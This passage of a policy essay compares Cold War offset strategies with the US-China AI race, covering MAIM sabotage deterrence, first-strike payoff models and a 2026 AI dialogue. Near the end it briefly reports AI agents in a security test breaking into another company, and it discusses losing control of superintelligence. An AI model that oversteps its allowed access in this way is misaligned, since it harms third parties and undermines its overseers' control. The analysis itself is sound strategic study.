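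The judgement about strategy seems fair, although the researchers acknowledge that the Pentagon might have reached the same view without Work. Russia had seized Crimea, China was building bases on reefs in the South China Sea, and a new president was openly hostile to Chinese trade practices. The researchers also wrote for the Pentagon's own history office and relied heavily on interviews with participants, who had reason to remember it as a success. The judgement about Silicon Valley is more generous, because the Pentagon also lost the help of one of the leading AI companies over Maven.

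### How far did it resemble the 1970s?

| | 1970s | 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main rivals | Soviet Union | China and Russia |
| Rivals' advantage | More soldiers and tanks | Similar weapons, used close to home |
| Problem | Stop later waves of Soviet tanks | Reach and fight in regions covered by enemy missiles |
| Source of technology | Mostly research the Pentagon paid for | Increasingly, commercial companies |
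| Length of the lead | Decades, in hindsight | Short, by Work's own forecast |

Perry's engineers could picture a column of tanks on a particular road in Germany and figure out how to destroy it. Work's problem was less definite, because a war over Taiwan would mostly involve ships, aircraft and missiles across a wide sea, while a war in the Baltic states would be fought largely on land. Officials also disagreed about the solution, with some naming AI and autonomy and others, including Hagel in his speech, leaving the technology open. In an early 2015 speech printed in Small Wars Journal, Work said it might be more accurate to speak of offset strategies in the plural.

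CNA's *AI and Autonomy Opportunities and Challenges* calls the source of funding the major difference from the first two offsets. The Pentagon had paid for most of the technology in those, so it had much control over who got it. Matt Turpin, who worked for the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, illustrated the change with Teddy Ruxpin, a talking toy bear of the 1980s. He said the United States had blocked its export to the Soviet Union because engineers there could have learned from its electronics. By the mid-2010s, Chinese companies would have been supplying those parts.

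Work therefore expected rivals to copy quickly, and said he did not expect the new network to provide "an enduring 40-year advantage". He hoped to stay slightly ahead by repeatedly moving first, so that even fast followers would remain behind. But China could spoil this plan without overtaking the United States everywhere. If it stayed close enough in military capability near its own coast, an American president could not count on winning there.

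*Beyond the Third Offset* (Hasik, 2018) raises a more basic objection, that it wasn't obvious what AI and autonomy would offset, and that they might not be fields in which the United States had a lasting advantage. Stephen Welby, the Pentagon's head of research, said that an offset strategy moves the competition away from a rival's strengths to an area where the United States has a "significant and sustainable advantage" (quoted in *The 1970s and Early 1980s*, DeBiase, 2017). Perry had moved it from tanks to electronics, in which the Soviet Union was years behind, but Work moved it from guided weapons to software, in which China had large companies, many engineers and plenty of data. By Welby's definition, the Third Offset looks more like an attempt to win an ordinary arms race than an offset.

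### "Intelligentized" warfare

Chinese officers read about the Third Offset much as Soviet officers had read about Assault Breaker. *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a CNAS report by Elsa Kania based on Chinese military writing, found that they followed American plans closely and at first seemed to fear a technological surprise. They were also impressed when Google's AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, in March 2016. Chinese theorists already divided modern warfare into a mechanised stage and an "informatized" one, built on computers and networks. They added an "intelligentized" stage, in which AI would affect everything from military intelligence to command.

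The idea became official in October 2017, when Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China should speed up the development of military "intelligentization". China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese armed forces have since described a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which China would use data analysis and AI to find weak points in the network that connects American forces, then attack those points with precision weapons.

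Some Chinese writers expected that commanders would have to leave more decisions to machines than Work expected, because combat would become too fast for people to follow. Work had hoped that copying American methods would force authoritarian armies to trust junior officers and so change their societies. But AI could suit a government that doesn't trust its junior officers. Chinese military newspapers often complain that Chinese commanders lack experience and judgement, and a machine that advises them, or reports on them to headquarters, might look like a remedy.

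Doctrine is weak evidence of what an army can do, and purchases are somewhat better. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a study from Georgetown University, examined 343 Chinese military contracts from 2020 for AI equipment, and estimated that the armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on such equipment. Much of this went on autonomous vehicles and intelligence analysis, which were also among Work's priorities. The Third Offset probably sped up the Chinese effort but can't have been its only cause, because China was pursuing AI for its economy too.

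### Numbers again

Later American programmes kept Work's technologies but not the name "Third Offset". In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, which was supposed to field thousands of cheap autonomous machines within two years. She said it would counter China's advantage in mass, meaning "more ships, more missiles, more people". This was closer to the original problem of the 1950s and 1970s than the Third Offset had been, though Replicator was partly an attempt to match China's numbers. By the deadline, it had reportedly delivered hundreds of machines. The Pentagon still requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for fiscal year 2026, nearly four times the yearly sum planned for the whole Third Offset. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth used his AI strategy to tell the armed forces to put new commercial AI models to use within 30 days of their public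 release.

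## How good a precedent is this competition for AI?

Hegseth's strategy treats AI as a way to make existing armed forces faster. Some researchers and executives expect a superintelligence that would be vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A country that controlled one might invent new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, but everybody could be in danger if the country lost control of it.

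In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence modelled on the Cold War, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect that if a state tries to reach superintelligence first, its rivals will sabotage the project, because its success and its failure would both threaten them. If every government knows this, none has much reason to try. The three think the world is already close to this situation.

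The sabotage could begin with spying, then move to hidden interference that makes a new model turn out badly. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on the cooling or power of data centres, and then bombing the data centres, though Hendrycks and his co-authors think bombing probably wouldn't be necessary. The last step would be threats against targets unrelated to AI.

They would let states keep competing, and they want the United States to make its own AI chips, build drones, attract foreign scientists, and use AI in military command and hacking. They describe this competition as "echoing the Cold War's containment strategy". They also distinguish two kinds of military advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state overpower its rivals, perhaps with a cyberweapon that destroys their infrastructure, but would leave their nuclear deterrents working. A "strategic monopoly" would also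 make those deterrents ineffective, for example by finding every submarine or stopping every missile.

Hendrycks and colleagues seem to imply that states could compete for the first kind of advantage as long as nobody seeks the second. But they also write that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI, so even subnuclear dominance could become a reason for sabotage. The line between the two kinds of advantage was also blurred in the Cold War. American precision weapons were meant to stop tanks, but a Soviet general listed his country's nuclear missiles among their targets.

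Hendrycks and his co-authors emphasise parallels with nuclear deterrence and arms control. The idea of an offset entered the AI debate separately. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Offset X Evolved* (2025) says that the think tank, which Schmidt founded in 2021, proposed an "Offset-X" strategy in one of its first reports. The contests in space, precision weapons and chips are a useful test of both ideas because they show what happened to deterrence when two rivals kept competing under it.

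### Sabotage has to come first

Under mutual assured destruction, a country retaliates after an attack, so a submarine crew can wait until there is no doubt that one has happened. Under MAIM, a country has to act before its rival finishes its AI project, and it may be too late if it waits for proof. This gives governments a reason to act early on weak evidence.

Nuclear weapons would still exist, and Hendrycks and his co-authors say that MAIM adds to mutual assured destruction rather than replacing it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. If he is right, winning an AI race would bring subnuclear dominance at most, and the loser could still retaliate against an attack on its homeland. The loser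 would then have less reason to risk a war by sabotaging the winner.

MAIM also requires each side to leave its AI projects exposed to attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that data centres above ground can't be defended against hypersonic missiles, and that building them underground would take three to five times as long. They suggest formal understandings not to fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 ABM Treaty, which kept the United States and the Soviet Union open to retaliation. That treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Each side could check much of the other's compliance by satellite, because interceptors and large radars are hard to hide.

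Satellites might also spot a bunker under construction, but they can't detect improvements in computer security. Companies need good security anyway to keep out criminals, and under the proposal they should also protect their models against well-financed terrorists. The defences would therefore have to stop terrorists but still let in American or Chinese intelligence. A government also can't easily prove that it could break in, because a rival shown the flaw would probably fix it. The F-117 had the same weakness as a deterrent while it was secret.

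### What counts as a bid for dominance?

Soviet planners could not tell what the Minuteman force was for. This problem is worse with AI, because a developer can use the same chips to answer customers' questions one week and train a new model the next.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want rivals to separate dangerous projects from ordinary services, and to enforce this, if necessary, by demanding inspections under threat of sabotage. They suggest that an AI system could inspect the code on site and report only whether the project kept to the rules, so that no secrets leaked. They call this idea speculative.

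Some Cold War technologies, such as the Moon rockets, were clearly no threat to nuclear forces. Others were harder to classify, such as the American forces that hunted submarines. AI looks more like submarine hunting. A country bidding for dominance would also need to take many of the measures that Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend for healthy competition, such as acquiring more chips, more scientists and better hacking tools, so a Chinese analyst watching the United States adopt them all would have good reason to worry.

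### Seeing into a data centre

Reconnaissance satellites helped end the missile gap, and both countries mostly left each other's satellites alone. Today's satellites can photograph a data centre and its power supply, which gives some idea of its size, but they can't detect a better training method. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are often inaccurate.

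The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the assumption that great powers would recognise the critical moment before a rival reached superintelligence. Its two examples of surprise at a rival's progress are Sputnik in 1957 and the cheap, capable models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The missile gap shows that countries can just as well overestimate a rival's progress. Under MAIM, such an overestimate could lead a country to sabotage a project that was far from superintelligence.

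Hendrycks and his co-authors are more optimistic about spying. They think an unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. That may be true of a company whose staff carry ordinary phones, but a secret government project would be harder to spy on.

They also compare inspections to the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed flights over other countries' territory. Eisenhower proposed such flights in 1955, but Khrushchev refused, and governments signed the treaty only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The treaty is therefore better evidence of what former rivals can agree on than of what current rivals can.

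### A lead of months

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb about four years after the first American one. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* says that Soviet scientists had "achieved parity" by then, but rough parity took two more decades. The United States had a large nuclear lead throughout that time but did not use it to disarm the Soviet Union.

Leads in AI are much shorter than they were in Cold War technology. In 1985 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union was four to six years behind in microprocessors. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023.

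Seven months isn't necessarily a small lead, because AI improves much faster than chips did. If the number of components on a chip doubles every two years, a country five years ahead has chips with about 5.7 times as many components (2^2.5). If the length of the tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, a model seven months ahead can complete tasks about 3.4 times as long (2^1.75). Component counts and task lengths aren't really comparable, but the two gaps are closer in size than five years and seven months suggest. If AI systems took over AI research and the doubling time fell to one month, a seven-month lead would become a 128-fold difference in task length.

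Diplomats would struggle to keep up with AI. The first SALT talks took two and a half years, from November 1969 to May 1972. If the task length doubled every four months, it would grow about 180-fold in that time. The Soviet General Staff, by contrast, had more than a decade to adapt to Assault Breaker.

But Assault Breaker, which the United States never fielded as a complete system, is also a reason to doubt that a research lead quickly becomes a military one. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that even if a superintelligence designed a missile defence, factories would still need time to build it. Rendall and colleagues write that some analysts expect spies to wipe out any lead before it matters. Spying helped the Soviet Union less than that, because its factories couldn't make good use of what its agents stole. A stolen AI model is a file that can run on any large enough set of suitable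 chips, so stealing one could save a rival much more time.

### When does a first strike pay?

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that mutual vulnerability restrains an AI race much as it restrained the nuclear one. David Tan, a finance researcher, disagrees in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), where he compares two simple calculations.

Suppose a country is considering a nuclear first strike. The strike costs I and has a chance p of destroying the enemy's weapons. If it works, the country wins a prize worth V. If it fails, the enemy retaliates and the country suffers a disaster worth D. The expected value of striking is pV − (1 − p)D − I. If waiting is safe and worth zero, a first strike pays only when

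V > (I + (1 − p)D) / p.

With I = 1 and D = 100, a strike with a 10% chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 910. At a 50% chance, the prize has to exceed 102. A larger D raises the threshold, so a worse war is easier to deter.

Now suppose two countries race to deploy an advanced AI, and the loser gets no share of the prize. This time p is the chance that the AI is aligned, meaning that it does what its makers intend. If it isn't, the disaster hits both countries. The country that deploys first can expect pV − (1 − p)D − I, and the other can expect −(1 − p)D. The disaster term is the same for both, so going first is better than coming second whenever V > I/p.

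| Chance of success | Prize needed for a nuclear first strike | Prize needed to deploy AI before a rival | Prize needed if one planner counted both countries' losses from the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 910 | 10 | 1,810 |
| 50% | 102 | 2 | 202 |
| 90% | 12 | 1.1 | 23 |

With a prize of 50 and a 50% chance of success, the country that deploys first can expect to lose 26, but it can expect to lose 50 if its rival deploys first. Each country therefore races to deploy even though it expects to lose by it. Tan calls this the "suicide region". A larger D makes the region wider, so in his model a serious but survivable AI accident wouldn't slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

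A country that thinks its AI is safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it gives itself a 50% chance of success and its rival only 40%, deploying first cuts the expected damage by 10 units, which is ten times the cost of deploying, so it would go first even if there were no prize.

### Is waiting safe?

In Tan's nuclear calculation, a country that waits is left alone. Cold War planners could not assume that. Suppose the enemy will strike first with probability q, and that being struck is also a loss of 100. At a 50% chance of success, the prize needed to justify a first strike is then 2 × (1 + (0.5 − q) × 100). If q is 40%, the prize needed falls from 102 to 22. If q is 50%, it falls to 2, the same as in the AI race.

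The horror of nuclear war was never enough by itself to deter a first strike. Missile submarines and hardened silos mattered because they made a first strike less likely to succeed, and so gave each side less reason to expect one from the other.

The AI calculation makes the opposite assumption, that the rival will certainly deploy if one's own country waits. If the rival might hold back too, part of the disaster stays in the comparison. With a 50% chance that the AI is aligned, the threshold changes like this:

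| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Prize needed to deploy first |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 102 |
| 50% | 52 |
| 90% | 12 |
| 100% | 2 |

Tan acknowledges a RAND study by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon (2025), which found that cooperation can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of going first. He replies that they model countries deciding whether to race, while he models a race already under way.

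It isn't clear that such a race has begun. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, did not think it had. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best people at every kind of mental work.) In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still thought China did not appear set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, Tan's starting point could become true because Americans believe it is.

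His other doubtful assumption is that the loser gets almost nothing. A country that kept its nuclear deterrent would probably keep its independence, and might soon copy the winner's technology. Tan does consider sharing the prize by treaty. With the numbers used here and a 50% chance of success, the loser would have to get about 49.5% of the prize for the race to slow to the pace that a single planner for both countries would choose. Smaller shares help much less, and giving the loser a quarter raises the threshold only from 2 to 4.

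Monitoring has mixed effects in Tan's model. A country that sees its rival is years from finishing can spend time on safety, but one that sees its rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system. Corona's photographs also reassured the United States while exposing the Soviet Union.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Rendall and colleagues think neither the United States nor China is likely to go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and they cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's 2025 essay on MAIM, *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, in support. Rendall and colleagues also find it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. For different views on that, they cite Hendrycks and his co-authors and a commentary on MAIM by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr.

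History mostly supports the doubters. The United States did not attack the Soviet bomb project between 1945 and 1949, when it had the only atomic weapons. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites, but decided against it even though China had no bomb yet. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and its programme continued.

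MAIM's threat is also much smaller than a nuclear one. In the West Berlin example, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of nuclear war was enough to deter an attack. A country hit by sabotage mostly just loses its project. Suppose a project costs 1 and would bring a prize worth 10. Sabotage makes the expected return negative only if it has more than a 90% chance of stopping the project for good. The threat of a few months' delay would deter very little.

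Hendrycks and his co-authors can reply that a saboteur may strike repeatedly and, if that fails, threaten other targets. Those larger threats would be severe enough to deter, but they are less credible. An American president would have to decide whether stopping a Chinese training run was worth risking the loss of Chicago. Eisenhower's critics raised the same problem about Berlin. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed.

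Covert sabotage has a different weakness, which is that the target may not recognize it and so may not be deterred from trying again. Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a country could mistake an attack for an ordinary fault and blame its own engineers. That mistake does make escalation less likely.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence. They object that MAIM would slow AI development rather than stop it, and could lead to escalation. Hendrycks and his co-authors would accept part of this objection, because they don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They want it to allow time for verification, and eventually for a slow, jointly supervised project.

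Rendall and colleagues see the biggest difference from earlier arms races as the possibility that people could lose control of AI itself. The Soviet Union never had to worry that a better American missile would escape American control and threaten both countries. This risk makes racing more dangerous than it was in the Cold War, but it also gives both governments a reason for caution that they didn't have with precision weapons, provided each thinks the other might be cautious too.

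### The dialogue of September 2026

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for the two countries to discuss AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. China's statement the following day used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

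The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In August 2026, METR, a group that tests AI systems, reported the kind of accident the channel might be needed for. AI agents in an OpenAI security test had broken into another American company, Hugging Face, that July. If agents like these broke into a Chinese laboratory, Chinese officials who expected sabotage might not believe it was an accident.

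The dialogue could be more important than the channel if it made each government think the other was less likely to go ahead regardless. In the example above, reducing that chance from 90% to 50% raises the prize needed to justify deploying first from 12 to 52. Talking is unlikely to achieve this by itself, especially while Trump proclaims "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). The SALT agreements relied on satellites that could count missile silos. For AI, each government would need a way to check what the other is training in its data centres, and the inspection methods proposed so far are mostly untested.
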